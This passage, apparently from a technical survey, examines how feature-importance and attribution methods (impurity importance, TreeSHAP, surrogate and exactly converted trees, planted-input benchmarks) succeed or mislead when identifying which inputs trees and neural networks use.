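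In the example with the two coins, the first coin the tree splits on gets an importance of 0 and the second gets all the importance, although the label depends on both in every case. The problem is milder for labels that are easier to learn. McTavish and colleagues use the label "a and b" with two fair coins, where a quarter of the cases are positive and G is 3/8. Splitting on a first reduces the impurity by 1/8. The split on b then applies to the half of the cases in which a is 1, and contributes 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. So b appears twice as important as a, but a tree that starts with b computes the same function and gives the opposite result. When McTavish and colleagues extended the example to ten relevant inputs and two irrelevant ones, some of the relevant inputs scored about as low as the irrelevant ones.

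An input's importance can even fall when its effect grows. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough, with all four combinations equally common. The first tree predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. It splits on fever first. When impurity is measured by variance, fever has an importance of 400 and cough has 800. The second tree adds 10 points for any patient with a cough. Cough now matters more, so the algorithm splits on it first, and cough's importance drops to 625 while fever's rises to 800. Counting how often a tree splits on each input has the same flaw.

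Impurity importance is also biased towards numerical inputs and inputs with many categories. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests*, Strobl and colleagues explained in 2007 that these inputs offer more places to split, so one of the splits is more likely to look good by chance.

A sample of four cases, two from each class, shows this with two noise inputs, both unrelated to the label. The first has two values and splits the cases two and two. With probability 1/3 this split separates the classes and reduces the impurity by 1/2. Otherwise the reduction is 0, so the average is 1/6, or about 0.17. The second input has four different values. It also allows a two-two split, plus two splits that separate one case from the other three and always reduce the impurity by 1/6. Its best split therefore reduces the impurity by 1/2 with probability 1/3 and by 1/6 otherwise, an average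 of about 0.28.

The bias also appears in totally randomised trees, which choose their splits without using the labels, so competition between inputs is not the only cause. Another is probably that a split can never increase the average impurity of the training cases, so splitting on a noise input can add a little to that input's importance but never reduce it. A tree can split on a numerical input many times along one path, but on a two-valued input only once.

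*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) proves a limit on how much importance noise inputs can receive on average. Under mild conditions the limit is d·log(np)/m, where d is the maximum depth, n the number of cases, p the number of inputs and m the smallest number of cases in a leaf. The limit is very loose. With 1,000 cases, 10 inputs, a maximum depth of 10 and single-case leaves, it is about 92, but importance based on the Gini impurity of two classes cannot exceed 1/2. Still, the formula suggests that the bias is worst in deep trees with small leaves, so limiting depth and requiring larger leaves should reduce it.

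The same paper proposes computing the impurity reductions on cases not used to train the tree. A split on noise may fit the training cases by chance, but this no longer inflates its measured impurity reduction. Permutation importance on test cases avoids the bias for the same reason. Conditional inference trees instead change the training by choosing an input with a statistical test before searching for a threshold, so inputs with more possible thresholds no longer have an advantage. None of these remedies breaks the tie between x1 and x2 in the test classifier, because the tie is a property of the data.

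### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for trees. The original algorithm, by Lundberg and colleagues, gets the expected score for each set of known inputs from the tree itself. Starting at the root, it sends the case down the usual branch at each split on a known input. At a split on an unknown input, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. This version is called path-dependent TreeSHAP. A later version, interventional TreeSHAP, estimates marginal SHAP.

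Let the test tree's score be +1 for a positive answer and −1 for a negative one. For the case (1, 1, 1), the expected score is 0 when no inputs are known and 1 when x1 is known. If only x2 is known, the tree still tests x1, and half the training cases went down each branch, so TreeSHAP's expected score stays at 0. Conditional SHAP instead averages over cases with x2 = 1, which are all positive, so its expected score is 1.

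| Known inputs | TreeSHAP, either version | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

With TreeSHAP, x1 adds 1 whether it comes before or after x2, so the values are (1, 0, 0). With conditional SHAP, whichever of the two comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, which averages to (1/2, 1/2, 0), so x2 gets 1/2 even though the tree never tests it. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that conditional SHAP gives an untested input 0 when that input is independent of all the others.

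Path-dependent TreeSHAP has its own weakness, because its values depend on the order of the splits as well as on the function. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* constructs two trees that compute the same function of two inputs but split on them in opposite orders. Their first splits reduce impurity almost equally, so training could easily produce either tree. For 27% of cases, the path-dependent values are about (−0.49, −0.25) for one tree and (−0.29, −0.45) for the other, so the first input appears to matter more in one tree and the second in the other. Marginal SHAP gives (−0.40, −0.35) for both trees. In another pair of equivalent trees, from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), the path-dependent values of the same input have opposite signs.

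This matters because US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main factors in the decision, and the order of the splits should not affect which factors they report. McTavish and colleagues list SHAP among the measures that are always the same for equivalent trees, which is true of marginal and conditional SHAP but not of path-dependent TreeSHAP. Interventional TreeSHAP is therefore better for finding out which inputs a tree uses, although it needs a reasonably large set of background cases and slows down as that set grows.

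### Forests and boosted ensembles

Single trees are often less accurate than combinations of many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the data, usually considers only a random selection of inputs at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. A boosted ensemble, such as one trained with the program XGBoost, adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

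Reading the splits is impractical in a model with several hundred trees. Each case follows a separate path in every tree, and almost every input is likely to appear in some split, even if it is only noise. Impurity importance and TreeSHAP still work, because analysts can average or add up the results from the individual trees. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP explains a prediction in 0.08 seconds for a model with 100 inputs and 1,000 trees of ten levels each. But the results are attributions, like those for a neural network, and nobody can check them by looking at the model.

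Combining trees can also make the results more stable. If the software breaks ties between x1 and x2 at random when fitting a forest to the test classifier, about half of the trees use each input, and their average score is about (x1 + x2)/2. This is half the network's score, and TreeSHAP gives about (1/2, 1/2, 0). The forest depends on both inputs, as the network does, although each tree depends on only one. If the software breaks ties by column order instead, every tree uses x1 and the forest is no different from a single tree.

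Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, tested how well single trees and boosted ensembles identify relevant inputs. They compared CART, optimal trees, XGBoost's own importance scores, and SHAP applied to the XGBoost model. In the first experiment, they used a tree with three splits to generate the target from three of six inputs, and added noise. The table shows each input's average share of importance with 5,000 cases and the lower of two noise levels.

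| Input | Share implied by the true tree | Optimal trees | CART | XGBoost | SHAP on XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three irrelevant inputs, each | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.008 to 0.011 | 0.065 to 0.066 |
| Fourth input | 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.019 | 0.141 |
| Fifth input | 0.1 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.034 | 0.136 |
| Sixth input | 0.8 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.919 | 0.526 |

At the higher noise level, SHAP gave each irrelevant input an importance of about 0.106, almost as much as the 0.115 it gave the relevant fifth input. In two further experiments, random trees determined the class from three of seven inputs. Optimal trees again gave the irrelevant inputs the least importance, and CART needed more data to do as well. When some inputs had only a few different values, the optimal trees seemed unaffected, but CART's results became more variable and improved more slowly as data was added, as expected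 from its bias towards inputs with many split points.

Dunn and colleagues conclude that XGBoost is ineffective for selecting inputs, with or without SHAP. But the comparison favours single trees, because a tree generated the data in every experiment. All three researchers work for Interpretable AI, which develops the optimal-tree software.

The SHAP values may also be an accurate description of the XGBoost model, since a boosted ensemble that has fitted some noise does use the irrelevant inputs. The true shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 are based on variance, which squares effects and so makes small ones look smaller. Average absolute SHAP values don't square effects, and even for a perfect model they would give the sixth input only about two thirds of the total. The irrelevant inputs should still get zero on either scale, so the experiments do show that XGBoost used inputs unrelated to the target.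 In the second experiment, with 5,000 training cases, it still classified 99.81% of new cases correctly, compared with 99.84% for the optimal trees and 99.66% for CART.

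## Turning the network into a tree

People can read a tree's tests, so one way to find out which inputs a network uses is to turn the network into a tree. Analysts can train a surrogate tree, an ordinary decision tree fitted to the network's predictions instead of the true labels. A surrogate tree is usually small but only approximates the network. Analysts can also rewrite the network's arithmetic as a tree that computes exactly the same function, but this tree is usually too large to read.

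### Surrogate trees

The simplest procedure is to run the network on many cases, replace each true label with the network's prediction, and train a tree on the result. Any tree algorithm will work, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that this includes solvers for optimal trees. The network can also label artificial cases, so the analyst can generate as much training data as needed.

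An algorithm from 1995 called TREPAN relies heavily on artificial cases. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grow the tree as follows:

1. Label every training case with the network's answer, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf where a split could improve the copy most. This is the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − agreement), where reach is the share of cases that arrive there and agreement is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network.
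3. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach the leaf, generate artificial cases that pass all the tests on the path, and label them with the network.
4. Find the single-input test that best separates the network's answers, then try to extend it to an m-of-n test, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
5. Stop splitting a leaf once the network almost certainly gives nearly all cases there the same answer, and stop altogether at 15 splits.

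The third step matters because an ordinary algorithm has few cases left near the bottom of the tree and often chooses the splits there badly. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm, which they trained on the true labels. The last column shows how often TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on test cases.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
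|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The copies were more accurate than C4.5's trees on all four datasets, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant.

Later researchers mostly kept the basic idea but changed the splits. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), m-of-n tests are awkward when there are many inputs, so several groups returned to ordinary tests. Dancey and colleagues, for example, kept TREPAN's artificial cases but trained a CART tree on them.

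Others made the tests more complicated so that trees could better match larger networks. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used tests that send a case x to the right with probability σ(w·x + b), where σ is the logistic function and the tree learns the weights w and the constant b for each test. They trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predicted probabilities. On images of handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels reached 96.76% accuracy, compared with 94.45% when they trained it on the true labels alone and 99.21% for the network. But each test is a weighted sum of all the pixels, so a list of the inputs the tree uses would include every pixel.

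*Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) also uses tests on weighted sums, but penalises the weights during training so that most become zero. The tree replaces only the last layers of an image network and takes 8,192 hidden features as inputs. It has 39 nodes, uses 1,366 of those features and misclassifies 7.90% of test images, against 6.79% for the network. The tree shows which hidden features separate the classes, but finding which pixels matter would require analysing those features further.

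Hada and colleagues doubt that trees with single-input tests can copy a network well except on small problems. They argue that the early successes came from problems where a tree trained directly was nearly as accurate as the network. This explanation fits three of TREPAN's four datasets. On the heart disease data, however, the directly trained C4.5 tree was 13.5 points less accurate than the network, while TREPAN's tree was only 2.7 points less accurate.

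### Fidelity, and where to measure it

The table's last column shows fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate and the network give the same answer. Fidelity can be high just because both classifiers are accurate. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of cases, even if neither is a copy of the other. A useful baseline is therefore how often a tree trained on the true labels agrees with the network. The surrogate should agree with it clearly more often.

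On the promoter data, the tree had a fidelity of 85.7% but copied fewer than half of the network's mistakes, so it would be little help to someone who wanted to know what causes them. There are two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed on 14.3% of cases and the network was more accurate by 3 points, which means that the tree was right and the network wrong in about 5.7% of cases. The network was wrong in 9.4% of cases overall, so both were wrong in about 3.7%.

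A surrogate can also miss what makes the network better than a simple model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to regression networks and found that some had high fidelity but none of the network's advantage in predicting the target. In several cases, they predicted the target worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Fidelity also depends on which cases we use to measure it. Suppose we train a surrogate on the test classifier's data, and it splits on x1. It agrees with the network on every case there, so its fidelity is 100%, but it doesn't show the network's dependence on x2. If we instead draw the three inputs independently, a quarter of the cases have x1 = +1 and x2 = −1. The surrogate classifies these as positive, but the network doesn't. They agree on all other cases, so fidelity falls to 75%.

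*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) measured fidelity both on test data and on inputs drawn uniformly at random, and found that the results often agreed closely. But the models it copied were tree ensembles, and this agreement may not carry over to networks with strongly correlated inputs. An exact check would remove the need to choose cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that comparing two trees exactly is fast, but deciding whether a tree matches an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for all large models.

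TREPAN would probably find the dependence on x2 if it needed artificial cases. It draws each input of an artificial case from that input's own distribution, which breaks the link between x1 and x2, as shuffling does. The network labels a case positive only if x1 and x2 are both +1, and TREPAN can express this with a single test that requires both conditions. The resulting tree would agree with the network on all four combinations of x1 and x2 and leave out x3.

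*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes a newer relative of TREPAN that uses PAC (probably approximately correct) theory to choose the amount of training data and the size of the tree. The theory bounds the number of cases needed to make a large error unlikely. This bound applies only to new cases drawn in the same way as the training cases, so if x1 = x2 in every training case, it doesn't prevent the tree from leaving out x2 when the network depends on it.

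It makes sense to report fidelity on both real cases and independently drawn ones. Fidelity on real cases shows whether the tree can stand in for the network in ordinary use. If fidelity is much lower on the independently drawn cases, the tree may be using different inputs from the network. Even when the two give the same answers, they may depend on different inputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models and found that matching predictions did not imply matching attributions. It recommends validating a surrogate at the level of analysis it will be used for, which here means changing one input and comparing how the tree and the network respond.

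### Exact conversion

We can call a ReLU unit on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network consists of weighted sums of weighted sums, and these collapse into a single weighted sum of the inputs. For a network with one hidden layer and no constants,

score = v · A · W · x

Here W holds the hidden units' weights, v holds the output weights, and A is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The product v·A·W gives the local weight of each input. Additional layers add more matrices to the product.

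The activation pattern is the list of which units are on. To build the tree, we test one unit at a time by checking whether its weighted sum is positive. In later layers the sum depends on which earlier units are on, but earlier tests on the branch have already determined that, so every test still uses a weighted sum of the inputs. Each leaf corresponds to one activation pattern and holds the local weights for that pattern. With m hidden units, the tree has up to 2^m leaves.

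*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) gives an algorithm, EC-DT, for building it and reports that the tree grows exponentially with the network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts networks that control machines into trees that match them for every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the data.

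The test classifier's tree tests whether x1 + x2 > 0 (h1), whether −x1 − x2 > 0 (h2) and whether x3 > 0 (h3). The units h1 and h2 cannot both be on. Each row of the table stands for two leaves, one with h3 on and one with h3 off.

| h1 | h2 | Local weights of x1, x2 and x3 | Occurs in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | (1, 1, 0) | yes |
| off | on | (1, 1, 0) | yes |
| off | off | (0, 0, 0) | no |

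The weights in this tree's leaves are a better guide to which inputs matter than its tests, which are misleading. The tree branches on x3 because h3 switches on and off there, and x3 is the only input with a test of its own. But x3 has zero weight in every leaf, and the leaves on either side of its test are identical, so it never affects the score. A ReLU network's score has no jumps, so an input with zero weight in every reachable leaf has no effect anywhere.

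### RENTT's cost and limits

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), an algorithm that does the conversion more efficiently. It runs the data through the network, records which activation patterns occur, and builds branches only for those patterns. Each case follows one path with one test per hidden unit, so the tree cannot have many more nodes than the number of cases times the number of hidden units.

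Monke and colleagues measured running time on three classification datasets and found that it grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with about 19 for EC-DT. By extrapolation, a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes to convert but would need 31 to 630 GB of memory. Networks with 12 hidden units became trees of 39 to 398 nodes. A network with 96 hidden units, which predicted forest types from a table of 581,012 cases, became a tree of 7.6 million nodes. Monke and colleagues consider the trees too complex to understand without further simplification.

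The conversion is exact only if the hidden units' activation functions are piecewise linear, like ReLU. Others, such as tanh, must be approximated with linear pieces, and each extra piece makes the tree much larger. Monke and colleagues also work out the theory for convolutional and recurrent networks, but their software handles only fully connected ones.

RENTT's tree has no branch for patterns missing from the data, which is a more serious limit for finding dependencies. On the test classifier, it would keep the first two rows of the table and drop the third. If the instrument that records x2 breaks and returns −1 for a case with x1 = +1, then h1 and h2 are both off and the tree gives no output. The software could add the branch later, but only by using the original network. The remaining leaves still give x2 a weight of 1, so they show that the network uses it.

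### The same explainer on the network and its tree

Two models with the same outputs can be used to test other methods, so Monke and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP and BreakDown on both the network and its tree. BreakDown fixes the inputs to the case's values one after another and records how the average prediction changes. The table shows the typical difference between the two sets of attributions, as a percentage of the attributions' average size.

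| Dataset | Task | LIME | SHAP | BreakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes progression | predict a number | 12% | 22% | 0.0001% |
| California housing | predict a number | 38% | 52% | 4% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 2 classes | 14% | 26% | 0.0005% |
| Iris | 3 classes | 248% | 270% | 226% |
| Wine | 3 classes | 150% | 249% | 225% |
| Car evaluation | 4 classes | 277% | 274% | 278% |

Monke and colleagues conclude that the methods depend on how a model is implemented, especially in classification. This is hard to accept because these explainers use only a model's outputs, except for path-dependent TreeSHAP, which uses the tree's structure. If an explainer that uses only outputs makes the same queries to two models and gets the same outputs, it must return the same attributions. The differences must therefore come from the queries or the outputs.

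Random sampling could account for the differences of 12% to 26% on the two diabetes datasets. LIME and SHAP draw cases at random, so two runs on the same network would also differ, and running each explainer twice on the network would show by how much. Sampling cannot explain BreakDown's results, because its attributions were almost identical on those datasets but differed by more than 200% on iris, wine and cars.

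Monke and colleagues suggest that the methods may be sensitive to the sharp boundaries between classes, or that small average attributions inflate the percentages. But the diabetes diagnosis network also has a boundary between classes, and BreakDown's difference there was close to zero. The three datasets with large differences are the ones with more than two classes, which suggests that the two models' outputs were in different formats. RENTT's leaves hold scores, which are converted to probabilities separately. If the explainer received probabilities from one model and scores or labels from the other, or was applied to a different class in each, it would be explaining two different quantities.

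Missing branches are another possible cause. SHAP and LIME query artificial cases, which can have activation patterns that never occur in the data, so a pruned tree may not match the network on those cases. This may have affected the results on the forest data. Monke and colleagues compared the network and the tree using two global methods, Shapley effects and SAGE, which use Shapley values to measure how much each input affects a model's output or its accuracy. On the forest data, the results differed by 321% and 141%, compared with 3% to 18% on the other datasets.

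### What RENTT's ground truth measures

Monke and colleagues also derive importances from the tree itself and call them the ground truth. The contribution of an input to a case's score is

C_j = w_j · x_j

where w_j is the weight of input j in the leaf that the case reaches. That weight is the slope of the score at the case, so C_j is exactly input times gradient, which anyone with access to the network's weights can compute without building a tree or paying its memory cost.

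The contributions describe the network correctly, but they rest on one of several definitions of importance, with an implicit baseline of zero. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour one interpretation of importance, yet they conclude that the other methods fail to capture the true importance. Their simplest example, a network trained to compute |x|, shows why this doesn't follow. RENTT's contribution is |x|, while SHAP's is |x| − 0.5 because SHAP compares each case with the average of |x| over the data, which is 0.5. Both are right, even though the reported difference between them is 199%.

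Differences in units cause much larger gaps. On the car data, SHAP and RENTT differ by 10,379%. RENTT's average contributions reach 6.43 there, which is possible for a score, but a SHAP value of a probability cannot exceed 1. The global methods use yet other units. For a network trained to compute 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, Shapley effects gave x1 about 12 to 16 times as much importance as x2. Shapley effects measure variance, which depends on the squares of the weights, so the ratio should be about 16, though Monke and colleagues treat the result as a distortion.

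On five of eight datasets, RENTT ranked the inputs similarly to Shapley effects and SAGE, with an agreement coefficient of at least 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The coefficient for the car data was only 0.005, but that ranking used signed values, so safety, with a contribution of −3.47, came last even though only two other inputs had contributions larger in absolute size. Ranking by absolute size gives a coefficient of 0.42. Some disagreement remains because RENTT puts the purchase price first, while the other two methods put safety first.

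RENTT's global figures also average over activation patterns instead of cases. A pattern that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times, so rare cases can change the ranking.

### Replacing the network

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not keep the network when the stakes are high. If a surrogate agrees with the network in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a rejected applicant cannot tell which group they are in. A surrogate that agreed in every case could replace the network. Rudin also argues that for tables with meaningful columns, there is usually an interpretable model about as accurate as the complex one. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Three rules based on age, sex and the number of previous offences predict rearrest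 about as well.

One of Monke and colleagues' experiments supports Rudin. Their network classified only 77% of irises correctly. The tree in scikit-learn's manual, which uses two tests of petal width, gets 96% right, although this figure is for the flowers used to train it.

RENTT converts the network exactly, so its tree agrees with the network on all the data and could replace it for that data. But with 7.6 million nodes, the tree would be no easier to understand. Monke and colleagues say that conversion avoids the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This seems too optimistic, since an explanation has to be short as well as faithful.

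One reply to Rudin is that simple models are sometimes much less accurate. Frosst and Hinton's soft trees reached 81.0% on a table of measurements of printed letters, even with help from a group of networks that reached 95.9%. Rudin could answer that a better interpretable model may exist, but someone has to find it. Another reply is that replacing a network doesn't explain the decisions it has already made. If a bank used the test classifier's network to refuse an applicant, switching to the tree that splits on x1 would stop future decisions from depending on x2, but it would not show whether x2 caused the refusal.

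As a compromise, Frosst and Hinton suggest training the tree with the network's help and then using the tree to make the decisions. Fidelity then no longer matters, because the tree is the model that needs explaining. TREPAN's results suggest that a tree trained this way can also be more accurate than one trained on the true labels. For a new system that works with tabular data, it seems sensible to try such a tree first and use a network only if it is clearly more accurate on new cases.

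## Testing the methods where the relevant inputs are known

In most real datasets, nobody knows which inputs determine the label, so researchers test attribution methods on artificial data in which they chose those inputs, known as planted inputs. The results can still be hard to interpret, because the researchers know how the label depends on the inputs but not how the trained network's output does.

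### Building and scoring a planted test

Suppose we draw random values for 20 inputs and compute the label from five of them. The other 15 are noise inputs, which have nothing to do with the label. We train a network on these cases, run each attribution method on new ones, and compare the attributions with the rule that produced the labels. The usual scores are:

- Rank correlation, which compares the order of the inputs by attribution with their true order. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.
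- Top-k precision, the share of the k planted inputs that are among the k inputs with the largest attributions. A random order would get 25% on average here.
- Noise share, the sum of the noise inputs' absolute attributions divided by the sum for all inputs. Spreading attribution evenly would give 75%.

It is best to report all of these measures. A method that assigned all the attribution to the same planted input in every case would have a noise share of zero, although it missed the other four. Rank correlation is also hard to interpret. The noise inputs all tie at a true attribution of zero, but most methods give them slightly different values, which lowers the correlation. Such a method scores only about 0.76 even if it ranks the five planted inputs first and in the right order.

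### The data's truth and the model's truth

In the test classifier's data, x1 determines the label and x2 is a copy of x1. The network uses both inputs, so the attributions (1, 1, 0) describe it correctly. But an experimenter who counts x1 as planted and everything else as noise would calculate a noise share of 50%.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish between the inputs that determine the label and those that influence the model's prediction. They criticise several earlier benchmarks for defining the ground truth without reference to the model. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) still defines it this way. It places geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures and treats any attribution to the background as an error, because the background does not predict the shape.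 That would be correct if the network had learned to ignore the background, but a network can also learn chance patterns in the backgrounds of its training pictures.

Setting the network's weights by hand avoids this uncertainty. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) paired artificial datasets with hand-set networks that each show one simple behaviour, such as a weighted sum, an interaction, or one input cancelling another. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions, first for the hand-set network and then for the trained one.

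| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.175 / 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.175 / 0.060 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.055 / 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.574 |
| LIME | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.179 / 0.253 |

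Errors are usually larger on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues expected this, because a trained network may not follow the rule exactly, and the error then includes its departure from the rule. Cancellation is an exception for the gradient methods. In the hand-set network, a cancelled unit has a slope of zero, so these methods give no credit to either of the conflicting inputs. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the conflict over many units, so some slopes remain nonzero.

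Even when the weights are set by hand, the correct attributions depend on how attribution is defined. Lee and colleagues define it by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. In the interaction networks, a binary switch c determines the weight of another input x. Suppose the weight is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1, and both inputs are 1, so the score is 3. Their formula sets x to zero first, which removes the whole score, and then sets c to zero, which changes nothing. The benchmark's correct answer is therefore 3 for x and 0 for c. Shapley values average over both orders and give 2 for x and 1 for c. This answer seems at least as good, since changing c alone would lower the score from 3 to 1, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

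Hand-set networks are most useful for finding mistakes in software. One such network has inputs that add the same amount to every class's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each unit's activation with its value at the baseline, should give these inputs zero attribution, but the version in Captum, a popular library, gave them large attributions. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities instead of the scores, and correcting this step reduced the error to zero. They acknowledge that results on hand-set networks may not hold for real ones.

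Researchers can also train a network and then measure how much its output depends on each input. In the tabular test by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, three inputs take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The true importance of an input is defined as the change in the network's output when that input moves down by one step. The changed case still resembles the rest of the data, and the result describes the network whatever it has learned. But it describes only the effect of a small change, so SHAP can differ from it without being wrong.

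### Katakam's benchmark

*AGOP-IxG*, which Raj Kiran Gupta Katakam published in May 2026, uses planted inputs and trained networks. Each task has 5,000 cases, 20 inputs and three classes. A rule computes a score for each class, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added, and the highest score determines the label. If we call the planted inputs a to f, the tasks are:

- Linear: each class's score is a weighted sum of a, b, c, d and e, with random weights.
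- Sparse: the scores are sin(a) + b², c·d + e, and cos(a + b) + d².
- Interaction: the scores are a·b + c, d·e + f, and a·d + b·e.

Katakam trained a network with four hidden layers on 80% of the cases, and repeated everything four times with new data. The networks classified 92.1%, 85.1% and 84.0% of the remaining cases correctly. Only correctly classified cases count towards the attribution scores.

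One of the five methods is Katakam's own. AGOP-IxG multiplies the gradient of a case by a matrix before multiplying it by the inputs. The matrix is the average gradient outer product,

M = (1/n) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ

where g_i is the gradient for training case i. The method keeps only the directions in which gradients are large across the training data, dropping those with less than 1% of the largest eigenvalue. The table shows the average noise share.

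| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Input times gradient | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| Even spread over all inputs | 75% | 75% | 70% |

LIME does well on the linear task, as expected of a method that fits a linear model, but on the other two tasks it is only slightly below an even spread. The next table gives rank correlation followed by top-k precision.

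| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 90% | 0.52, 51% | 0.53, 52% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 80% | 0.51, 52% | 0.47, 48% |
| LIME | 0.70, 92% | 0.36, 42% | 0.23, 37% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56, 69% | 0.40, 44% | 0.43, 46% |
| Input times gradient | 0.52, 64% | 0.40, 44% | 0.43, 47% |

Some of these figures are better than they look. In the linear task, ties limit the rank correlation of nearly any method to 0.76, so 0.71 is close to the maximum. The true attributions in that task use only the score of the winning class. If the same holds for the sparse task, only two or three inputs have a nonzero true attribution in each case, and the limit on rank correlation would fall to 0.52 or 0.62, depending on the class. Top-k precision would also be limited, because only two or three of the five listed inputs could be correct.

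Using one class's score also makes the true attributions questionable. In the sparse task, when the first class has the highest score, e gets a true attribution of zero because it is not in that score, even though raising e far enough would change the prediction to the second class. The labels depend only on which score is highest, so a network can fit them without learning the three scores separately. Adding the same amount to all three scores changes no prediction, but it can change the attributions for each score.

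Katakam also ran ROAR, which retrains the network without the top-ranked inputs, on two real datasets. One is used to predict income from census records, and the other to predict which credit card clients will default. Averaged over removals of up to half the inputs, accuracy ranged across methods from 78.8% to 80.1% on the income data and from 74.9% to 76.7% on the credit data. Lower accuracy is better because it suggests that the removed inputs were more useful for prediction. AGOP-IxG ranked last on the income data and third on the credit data.

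Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important inputs. The comparison includes no random ranking, so the result could also mean that it hardly matters which inputs are removed. The credit data are especially uninformative because the original network was slightly less accurate than always predicting "no default". It was right 77.4% of the time, while about 78% of the clients did not default.

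### What attribution to noise inputs means

The network may really use the noise inputs, which would help explain SHAP's noise share of 50% on the interaction task. Katakam reports 100% accuracy on the training labels and attributes the errors on new cases in the sparse and interaction tasks to unavoidable label noise. If that is right, about 15% of the 4,000 training labels (roughly 600) contradict the rule, and the network has fitted all of them. To do this, it had to separate each mislabelled case from correctly labelled cases with similar planted inputs, which is easy to do using differences in the noise inputs.

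Katakam excludes misclassified cases because the network may have used other inputs to reach a wrong answer. But the same network still uses the noise inputs when its answer is correct.

The results for input times gradient support this explanation. An input's true attribution is the slope of the rule's score with respect to that input, multiplied by the input's distance from its mean. Input times gradient applies the same formula to the network's score. Software computes a network's slopes almost exactly, so this method's noise share of 30% to 54% must come from the network. The network's scores have substantial slopes with respect to the noise inputs, at least for small changes. Monke and colleagues define the ground truth for RENTT as input times gradient, so by their definition this method describes the network perfectly, although it does worst on the linear task.

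Suppose a network trained on the test classifier's data learns the score x1 + x2 + 0.5·x3 and still classifies every case correctly. The correct attributions for (1, 1, 1) are (1, 1, 0.5), with a noise share of 20%. A method that returned (1, 1, 0) would get a perfect noise share of 0% but miss the network's dependence on x3.

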